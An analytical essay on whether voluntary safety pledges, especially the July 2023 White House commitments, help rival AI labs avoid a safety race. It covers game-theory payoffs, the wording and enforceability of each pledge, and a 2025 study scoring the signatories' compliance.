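# Voluntary Safety Pledges as a Way for Rival AI Labs to Coordinate

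## The argument that shared pledges can restrain a safety race

A voluntary safety pledge is a public promise by an AI company to test, secure or hold back its systems in ways no law requires. The pledges that matter most come from labs, the field's term for the handful of companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Labs have made pledges alone, in policies on their websites, and together, as when seven companies agreed to a list of safety commitments at the White House in July 2023.

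One argument for safety pledges is that a company that has publicly promised to test a model is more likely to test it. Another is that pledges can influence rival labs. Safety work takes time and money. A lab that spends three months testing a model for dangerous abilities may see a rival launch first, and managers who expect this may drop the tests even though they think them worthwhile. When several labs reason this way, they enter a safety race, in which each cuts safety work because it fears that careful labs will lose ground. If the labs all publicly promise the same precautions, each has some reason to expect the others to spend the time and money too, and so has less reason to fear falling behind. A pledge that works this way is a coordination device, meaning anything that lets rivals expect the same conduct from one another and act on that expectation.

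### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, are about equally strong. Each can be careful and finish its safety work before launch, or be hasty and skip it. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number is better for that lab.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

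If two rival labs are both careful, they share the market and have reason to trust their products. If only one is hasty, it launches first and takes most of the customers. If both are hasty, neither gains a lead and both sell riskier systems.

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 3 points for being careful and 4 for rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for rushing. Rushing earns A one more point either way, so A rushes, and B does the same for the same reason. They end up with 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both were careful, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

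These numbers are a problem for pledges, because A does better by rushing even if it is certain that B will keep its promise. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability p. Care is then worth 3p to A, and haste is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is one point more whatever p is.

The result changes if the lone hasty lab gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust an untested product or because breaking a promise carries some penalty. Care is still worth 3p, but haste is now worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so care is the better choice when p is above one half. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so, and a believable pledge could move both labs from haste to care. Whether reassurance can have any effect therefore depends on which game the labs are in, and nobody can observe their payoffs directly.

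### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a careful version of the argument at OpenAI in 2019, four years before the White House pledges. Their paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, examines why AI companies might invest less in safety than they would like.

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive for the seller. Askell and colleagues thought all of these pressures were weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and in 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI. When one company speeds up by cutting safety work, its rivals can expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut as well. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies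 also profit from launching early, but they have not had a similar decline in safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and the market enforce a minimum level of safety.

The whole analysis assumes that being first is worth at least a moderate amount. Askell and colleagues were open about this, and noted that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can borrow the leader's research and wait for the market and the rules to become clearer. They offered the paper as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also stressed that cooperating on safety does not mean ceasing to compete: companies can agree to keep up their safety spending and fight over everything else. (Where antitrust law draws that line was unclear enough that Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2023.)

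They used the general form of the payoff table to derive five factors that make cooperation more likely. The calculations above are theirs, with numbers in place of the variables.

| Factor | Meaning | Place in the two-lab example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab thinks the other will probably be careful | The probability p |
| Shared upside | Joint care is worth a lot | The 3 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone does little damage | The 0 |
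| Low advantage | Being hasty alone gains little | The 4 |
| Shared downside | Joint haste is bad for both | The 1 |

A public pledge most directly affects how much rivals trust each other. Askell and colleagues did not treat pledges as a separate remedy, but they argued that when a company is open about its intentions and actions, its rivals think it more likely to cooperate. They saw some value in the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose signatories endorsed avoiding an arms race. They wrote that such statements let the parties "stabilize their expectations", though they admitted that the content was still abstract. Trust can also fall, because a company that visibly loses trust in another should expect the other to trust it less in return. If a lab publicly broke its pledge, the industry might therefore become more suspicious than if nobody had promised anything.

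A pledge can also reduce the advantage of rushing alone if a lab that breaks it would lose staff, customers or goodwill in government. Such losses are one way to make a pledge binding, meaning that a lab loses something by breaking it. Law, money and the reaction of rivals are others. Exposure is harder to reduce, because a lab that keeps an unconditional promise while its rivals rush still gets the payoff of 0. A conditional pledge, a promise to do something only if or only as long as rivals do it too, would limit the damage by letting the lab stop. The shared upside and downside depend mostly on the market and on how dangerous hasty systems turn out to be, and a pledge does little to change either. Since trust alone cannot end a race with the original payoffs, a pledge's effect depends heavily on what a lab loses by breaking it.

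### Promising together and leading by example

People who favour pledges often treat two mechanisms as one. In a joint pledge, labs make their promises at the same time, and each does its safety work because it expects the others to do theirs. In what Anthropic calls the race to the top, one lab adopts a practice without waiting for the others, and competition for staff, customers and press attention makes them follow.

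Unlike the joint pledge, the race to the top needs almost no trust, because it changes the payoffs for care and haste. In the original table, a lone careful lab gets 0 and a lone hasty lab gets 4. If enough engineers and customers switch to the careful lab to move two points to it from the hasty one, each lab gets 2. Care then beats haste against both a careful rival (3 against 2) and a hasty one (2 against 1), and the race ends without any promise. If the switching moves less than one point, haste still wins in both cases, so the outcome depends on how strongly staff and customers respond.

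Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competitors respond strongly when a lab adopts good safety practices. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, good practices attract talent and push competitors to match them, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. His most concrete example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and according to Amodei many of them joined because of some responsible practice, "X". When such a candidate accepts, he says, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares all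 this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is implicit and scattered.

The story is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and a manager who keeps losing them for the same stated reason will probably notice. It is weaker as evidence, because it comes from the head of the company it flatters and the passage names neither a practice nor a competitor. A company can also become more interested in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism should work best for things candidates can see from outside, such as a published policy, and much less well for things only insiders can judge, such as how thorough a test is.

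By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was distinguishing between the two mechanisms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the one just described, Amodei (2026) unilaterally committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a lab. He treated common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress as a separate step that he said would require coordination across the industry.

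### What the labs said in 2023

The statements from 2023 are less tidy, and they contain less of the joint-pledge argument than one might expect.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) listed competitive races as one way companies or nations could end up deploying untrustworthy systems. Anthropic also planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate both the models' capabilities and their safety. A rival would need to be able to read and check such a promise before relying on it, but Anthropic did not make that connection. It presented the plan as part of managing its own trade-offs.

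OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with the GPT-4 model that same month, warned more bluntly of "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", the spread of bad norms and faster AI timelines. OpenAI gave this concern as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. It also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited a further six months, which it did not do, and less if it publicised the model more quietly than it had GPT-3.

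In that section, OpenAI considered only measures it could take alone. The closest it came to a promise about rivals is a footnote quoting its charter, which offers to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The system card is good evidence that people at OpenAI feared a safety race, but poor evidence that they thought shared pledges would stop one. The 2019 paper remains the better source for that view.

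Anthropic came closest to making the full argument in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework (a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards). The policy required Anthropic to pause training if its models outgrew its precautions, so it would have to solve the safety problem to move on to the next model. Anthropic hoped that, "if adopted as a standard across frontier labs", such a policy might create a "race to the top" in which labs competed by solving safety problems. That phrase is also used for leading by example, but this hope depends on all the leading labs accepting the same restriction, as in a joint pledge, because a pause by one lab does not require the others to solve anything.

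Anthropic also made separate claims about pledges and about law. Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announcement. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, called the safety measures in the new Claude 2 model a contribution to a race to the top and hoped they would inspire others to raise their standards. He endorsed the pledges in more limited terms. The pledges committed "some companies" to test their models, he noted, whereas legislation could require tests of all models and make passing them a condition of release. He accepted that such rules might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also worried about people no pledge would reach, who might build their own systems, steal a model or adapt one that its developer had released openly.

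In his spoken remarks, Amodei told the senators that "private action is not enough" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). That autumn, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he described company policies as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it", and hoped that companies and countries would build on each other's ideas.

In 2023, Anthropic made a fairly modest claim for pledges. It presented them as a start and a trial run, and looked to law to cover companies that would not sign or comply. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, said the White House commitments might become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

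### A lab can sign and then defect

Richard Blumenthal, the senator who chaired the July hearing, praised the White House commitments but immediately called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He returned to the point near the end, saying that companies can cut corners under economic pressure, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified, answered "No" when a senator asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself.

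In the payoff table, B gets 1 from rushing if A expects this and rushes too, but 4 if A believes B's pledge and is careful. A pledge that rivals believe, and that carries no penalty for breaking it, therefore raises the reward for breaking it.

A lab can also defect without meaning to. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who testified alongside Russell and Amodei, thought the companies that had signed probably had different interpretations of what counts as a dangerous system. If so, one lab could in good faith skip a test that another believed it had promised. Askell and colleagues raised this problem in 2019, when they listed the simplifications in their own model. They wrote that real companies cooperate to varying degrees, and that there may be no clear line between keeping a vague agreement and breaking it. Rivals then have no definite breach to respond to. This seems to me the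 more serious half of the objection, since even a heavy penalty for breaking a promise does little if nobody can tell when a lab has broken it.

Askell and colleagues proposed openness as the remedy. Labs could explain their release decisions, admit visitors and open their systems to scrutiny, preferably in small reciprocal steps so that neither side risks much at once. Repeated dealings also help, because a lab that expects to face the same rivals again has more to lose by cheating.

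### A careful leader may speed up the field

A different problem with the race to the top is that a lab has to be worth imitating to influence other labs. In practice, this means building models near the frontier, which puts competitive pressure on the other labs.

In March 2023, Anthropic argued that useful safety research requires large models, but conceded that such research could accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only once the gap to the best public systems had narrowed. Some readers doubted that this restraint had achieved much. In a forum discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter guessed, with about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of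 Claude. That is speculation, but it shows how a lab might speed up a race without releasing anything.

Later critics could cite specific releases. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, before it released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it said did so. OpenAI's forecasting exercise gives some support to the general worry about releases, because its forecasters expected the timing and publicity of a single launch to affect the pace of the whole field. A commenter on Amodei's summit remarks made the more basic objection that letting companies develop safety measures and race to the top "still allows a race to AGI in the first place". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

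Amodei grants much of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and he calls this a real tension. He replies that Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension, with many mistakes, and that its record supports the strategy overall. He says that at many points the company gave up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. His reply builds on his 2023 testimony, in which he argued that if the United States abandoned the technology, it would pass to adversaries, and that the best defences against powerful AI often require powerful AI.

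If the sacrifices were as large as Amodei says, they show that Anthropic was willing to give up a lot for caution, but not that the field became safer or slower. Establishing that would require knowing what OpenAI, Google and the rest would have done had Anthropic never existed. Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. This helps his case against people who think the strategy requires winning, but it weakens the case for being in front. If a lab in second or third place could have most of the same influence on its rivals, it could avoid much of the acceleration that comes with leading. Amodei does not estimate how much influence it would lose.

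## What the July 2023 White House pledges required

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed at the White House to eight pledges on how they would test, secure and describe their AI systems. President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to NPR's *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence* (2023). The pledges could ease competitive pressure on safety only if they were concrete enough for each lab to tell whether the others were keeping them.

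The list of signatories was a fairly good start. Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank CNAS, thought the seven included most of the organisations able to build frontier systems (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Seamans pointed out that Apple and Elon Musk's company xAI were missing (*Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on 12 September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024), but xAI was on none of the three lists.

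### The eight pledges

The full text of the pledges is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each pledge has a one-sentence heading and a longer explanation, and the explanation is often weaker than the heading.

| Pledge | Operative words | Could an outsider spot a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangers | "developing" a testing "regime" | Only a complete failure to test |
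| 2. Share information on risks | "work toward"; "establish or join a forum" | Membership yes, sharing no |
| 3. Protect unreleased models | "invest in"; "limiting access" | Rarely, unless there is a leak |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | "establishing" bounties, contests or prizes | Yes |
| 5. Mark AI-made audio and images | "develop robust mechanisms" | Partly |
| 6. Report on models | "publish reports" | Yes, if a report never appears |
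| 7. Study risks to society | "prioritize"; "empowering" | No |
| 8. Use AI for social problems | "support research and development" | No |

In the heading of Pledge 1, the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails or how someone could misuse it. In the explanation, they commit to advancing research on testing and to developing a testing regime for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They promise "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the effects of giving models tools, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. An outsider might notice if a lab launched a major model without any outside testing, but it would be much harder to detect minimal testing, such as giving one consultant two days with an early version. The law firm WilmerHale noted in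 *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that the companies had not agreed on common tests or benchmarks.

The timing of the testing is also uncertain. The White House promised testing of AI systems "before their release" in the fact sheet it issued that day, available in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but those words do not appear in pledge 1. A lab that launched a model and brought in outside testers a month later would contradict the fact sheet, but it could argue it had kept the pledge. The testing commitment also covers only public releases, so a lab could use a powerful model internally without testing it.

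Under pledge 2, the companies would "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards. Anyone can check whether a company belongs to such a forum, but the pledge doesn't specify what members will tell one another. The forum "can facilitate" information sharing, so a company could join, reveal very little and still claim to have kept its promise.

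Pledge 3 covers model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The companies agreed to give access only to staff who need it, watch for insider threats and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". These are concrete steps, but the public can't see them. The standard for insider threats is the protection each company gives its own most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards those poorly could meet the standard while guarding its weights poorly.

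The pledge is meant to prevent theft and leaks of model weights, and it barely restricts a company that chooses to publish them. In the fact sheet, the White House wrote that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company could meet that condition with a brief review of the risks. Paul Scharre, also at CNAS, called the line a "gaping hole", because other people can strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights. Meta had released Llama 2 that month, and according to Scharre an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

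In Pledge 4, the companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to add those systems to an existing bug bounty programme. This pledge is the easiest to check because outsiders can see whether a programme exists and what it covers. However, it sets no minimum prize and does not require the companies to fix the flaws that people report.

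Pledge 5 is more specific than most, since the companies promised tools for determining whether a piece of audio or visual content came from their systems. The duty to mark content applies only to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", so a company can avoid it by never finishing a watermark. The pledge exempts text, which Caleb Withers of CNAS called a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time mostly produced text. The burden also varied by company. Anthropic still stated on its transparency page in August 2025 that it did not offer image outputs, so the promise to watermark images required almost nothing of it.

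Pledge 6 committed the companies to publishing a report for every "new significant model public release", covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. A missing report is easy to notice, but a late or thin one is harder to object to because the pledge sets no deadline and, as WilmerHale observed, no required level of detail. Labs may also withhold dangerous-capability test results that would be irresponsible to disclose. The exception is sensible, but each lab decides when to use it.

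The last two pledges state aims without requiring specific actions. Pledge 7 is to "prioritize" research on societal risks and to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, wrote that these employees had been among the first to lose their jobs in the recent wave of technology layoffs. The pledge specifies no budget or number of staff, so a company could sign it, halve its team and still describe the work as a priority.

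In Pledge 8, the companies promised to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" that help with problems such as climate change and cancer. That may be worthwhile, but it does nothing to slow a race, and a lab could cite it as a reason to build the next model sooner.

### Which models, and for how long

The pledges that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the existing models. As Fist pointed out, this excluded models no more powerful than GPT-4, as well as systems built for one kind of task. The companies did not specify a measure of overall power, such as a test score or an amount of computing.

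It is also unclear whether "current" refers to the frontier in July 2023 or on the day a model is released. The first reading covers every model clearly stronger than GPT-4, whoever builds it. The second covers only a model that beats everything on the market, so a lab in second place could launch a model just below the leader's without testing it or publishing a report. Under the theory of a safety race, that lab should feel the most pressure to cut corners.

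According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September signatories' pledges applied instead to models more powerful than the company's own best. If Cohere, which signed in September, and Amazon, which signed in July, each released a model that was better than its last one but worse than GPT-4, only Cohere's would be covered. The September version was also softer in places. Companies had to pay attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the duties to test and share information were now subject to privacy laws, regulations and contracts.

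In both versions, companies "intend" the pledges to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues come into force". That could be a long time, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* called the date an open question because American legislators were still gathering information. The pledges do not specify which country's regulations count, or whether a state law is enough. Anthropic now has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, according to its July 2026 transparency page. A lab could argue that such a law had replaced some of its pledges, and a critic could just as reasonably disagree.

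A small example of the resulting confusion came in March 2025, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project noticed that the Biden-era pledges had disappeared from Anthropic's website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that this was not "a change in substance" and that the company continued to follow them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The original pledges include no procedure for withdrawing, so a rival that noticed the deletion would have had to guess or ask whether Anthropic still followed them.

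### What a checkable pledge would look like

The pledges also lack deadlines, a danger level at which a lab must stop, regular compliance reports and penalties. In the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, O'Brien and Miller noted that the companies had not said who would audit their technology or hold them accountable. According to NPR's *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI*, the White House could point to one upcoming example of outside testing, at a hacking convention in Las Vegas that August, but it was unclear who would do the rest.

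Pledge 1 could have looked something like this:

> Before releasing any model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the company will give two independent testers at least 30 days with the version it plans to release. The testers will measure how much the model helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If the result exceeds a limit that the company published before training, the company will not release the model. Otherwise, it will publish the testers' report on launch day, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If the company misses any of these steps, it will announce the failure within a week.

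The numbers are only illustrative. With a rule like this, an outsider could tell which models are covered, who tests them, for how long and what happens if they fail. The 2023 pledges didn't say what would happen if a model failed, which was a serious omission. GovAI noted that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect release decisions, or whether outside experts would see the final version of a model. A lab could test a model thoroughly, find something alarming and launch it anyway without breaking pledge 1. My rewritten pledge has no penalty either, but it would make a breach visible to customers, staff and rivals, who could then react.

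The companies had a partial excuse for being vague. They called evaluating models "an open area of scientific inquiry", and in 2023 it would have been hard to choose a sound limit on how much a model could help someone with biological weapons. A bad limit might have given false comfort or become outdated within months. But they could have named their testers, promised them 30 days for testing and set a date for publishing the results without better science.

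### Could anyone enforce the pledges?

The White House seemed to want the pledges to have some force. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told NPR that the government would use "every lever that we have" to enforce them, but added that "we do need legislation". He said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that a law would give the government authority to hold companies accountable and make their actions "enduring". The White House text also calls the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

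A lab would probably struggle to enforce the pledges against a rival under contract law. An American contract normally requires an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something, and terms definite enough for a court to recognise a breach. The 2023 text lists what the companies would do, with nothing promised in return. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. A lab that paid for months of testing because it trusted its rivals might try this argument. It would have to persuade a judge that the rivals had promised it something, and that "work toward" or "prioritize" was definite enough to enforce.

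The more plausible route is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. The law firm Kelley Drye made this case in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, including a promise to follow a voluntary code. It had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with two voluntary programmes for transferring personal data from Europe. Senior figures from all seven AI companies had publicly affirmed the pledges, and some companies had repeated them on their websites. Kelley Drye accepted that much of the wording left "wiggle room", but thought that at least the promises to test models and report on them were specific enough to enforce. State authorities have almost identical powers.

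The firm also argued that careful wording might protect the companies less than they hoped. In a deception case, the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer. The fact sheet's phrase "before their release" might therefore count against a lab that tested too late, though the lab could reply that the White House wrote those words. According to Nonnecke, the promised tests and reports would also help the FTC by producing documents it could use as evidence.

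This argument is good but narrow. Under the standard quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a deceptive statement must be material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company that falsely claims to have tested its chatbot for bias fits that description fairly well. It is harder to show that customers chose a chatbot because of how its maker protected the model's weights. Deception law also punishes a gap between words and conduct, so a lab that openly withdrew its pledge before cutting its tests would be in a much stronger position than one that cut them secretly. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise pledge than a vague one.

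The FTC has since applied this power to AI companies, but the examples I know of concern other promises. Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* cites a January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had not signed the White House pledges, over its claims about an AI "robot lawyer." In a warning about customer data, the FTC told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where" they made them, according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. That principle could easily cover a speech at the White House. A policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026 addresses companies that secretly steer their AI systems' answers to users. The FTC is willing to treat AI companies' claims as potentially deceptive, but none of these examples shows how a court would read the vaguer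 2023 pledges.

### What rivals could expect from one another

Each of the seven companies' pledges applied regardless of what the other six did. One advantage was that no lab could use a rival's bad behaviour as an excuse. But a careful lab would still get the payoff of 0 from the two-lab example if its rivals rushed.

The pledges also required little that the labs were not already doing. WilmerHale noted that many AI companies already used red-teaming. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* made the same point and added that several already published some information about their models. OpenAI had released its long safety report on GPT-4 four months earlier. Labs also had a commercial reason to protect weights that, by Fist's estimate, cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. Marking images and building detection tools may have required substantial new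 work from the companies that made image generators. I cannot find one among the other pledges that clearly required a lab to delay a launch or give up revenue.

Some critics thought this was deliberate. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that established firms could "game" such agreements to their benefit while newcomers had no say. Kelley Drye said, more mildly, that the companies had agreed only to commitments they wanted to make.

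A promise to continue an existing practice can still be useful, because a firm minimum could keep labs from gradually abandoning it. But the 2023 minimum was so low that a lab could claim to have kept pledge 1 whether it spent three days or three months on outside testing. Managers at a lab that spends three months would worry that a rival is spending only three days, and the pledge gives them no reason to expect otherwise.

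There is still a reasonable defence of the text. OODA Loop's *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* called it a step forward to get these "bitter rivals" to agree to anything, and Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent". After July 2023, every signatory had publicly accepted that outside experts should test powerful models for risks including self-replication and help with biological weapons. A lab that later dismissed such tests as unnecessary would have had to explain its change of mind. Nonnecke also argued that voluntary openness could come sooner than compulsory disclosure, since companies might challenge a disclosure law as a violation of free speech. On those grounds, a court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish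 information about political advertisements.

I find the forum the most convincing part of this defence. Four of the signatories set up the Frontier Model Forum within five days of signing, and regular meetings give rivals a chance to agree on details they left out of the original text. GovAI thought the White House's support for sharing safety information might also ease other researchers' concern that antitrust law could limit cooperation on AI safety.

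The White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action". In the autumn of 2023, it issued an executive order that it said "built on" them. President Trump later revoked that order, but the pledges still applied because the order's repeal is not one of the conditions for ending them.

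## How far the 2023 signatories kept their pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on whether the sixteen signatories kept their promises. It looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024 and found it for only about half of the items checked.

### How the study scored the companies

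Wang and colleagues turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original text. Pledge 7, on risks to society, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. Leaks, news reports and other people's analyses did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship model.

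Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the pledges' ambiguous wording. Rival labs judging one another would have less information and more suspicion, so they would presumably disagree more often.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 per cent). Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The mean score was 53 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed that September.

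| Pledge | All 16 companies | July 2023 signatories | September 2023 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 6. Report on models | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| 7. Study risks to society | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| 2. Share information on risks | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| 1. Test models for dangers | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| 8. Use AI for social problems | 35% | 43% | 33% |
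| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| 3. Protect unreleased models | 23% | 38% | 13% |

The two right-hand columns average the study's scores for the individual companies. The figures for protecting models depend on Palantir, which gets full marks in the study's tables but zero in its summary. If Palantir is given zero, the overall average falls to 17 per cent and the September signatories' average falls to zero.

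The companies scored highest on the pledge to mark audio and image content, but that score is partly inflated. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those got full marks anyway. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent, which is a real achievement. It is hard to credit that result to the White House rather than to the industry body that sets standards for labelling content, because six of the eight sat on that body's steering committee.

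Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories did so much better because the pledges suited their existing business better. Inflection's result supports that view. It signed in July with the leaders but scored 37 per cent, level with the weakest of the September group. The other six July signatories, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, took the top six places. The forum may have helped, as it publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep such promises. But the labs that set up a safety forum are also the most likely to have already had safety staff and published test results.

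### What a point is worth

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies promised to publish information only in pledge 6, and a lab with excellent security might sensibly keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some of the zeros look doubtful. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each got a point for letting outsiders attack their models but none for attacking the models themselves, though a company that invites outside attackers has very probably tried a few attacks itself first. Google got no point for sharing information with governments, yet it had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Safety Institute for evaluation, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

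Some of the points are generous too. All sixteen companies got one for joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared information about risks there, and only seven companies got the separate point for sharing it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The researchers had decided to credit any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct contradicted it.

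Earlier audits found the same mix of formal compliance and limited action. In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outside testers and reporting publicly.

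That same summer, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the labs. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the pledges, but often weakly. OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, and Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on the bounty pledge. The scores alone do not show whether the two companies had widened their programmes by December or the study used a looser standard.

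The larger gap is that the scores do not show whether the pledges changed what companies did. OpenAI could have scored 83 per cent whether the pledges changed a great deal there or nothing. The researchers counted anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so for indicators not tied to the flagship model, a practice from that spring could earn a point for a promise made in July. They recommend that companies signing future pledges publish a report after six months, partly to clarify whether the companies are doing anything they would not have done anyway.

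### Did costly precautions spread?

If the pledges helped labs coordinate, labs should have started taking expensive precautions after July 2023 because each expected the others to do the same. The study can't show whether they did, because it scored the companies only once and nobody had scored them on the same indicators in June 2023. It does show how many companies had publicly adopted each practice seventeen months after the first signing, and some of those practices cost much more than others.

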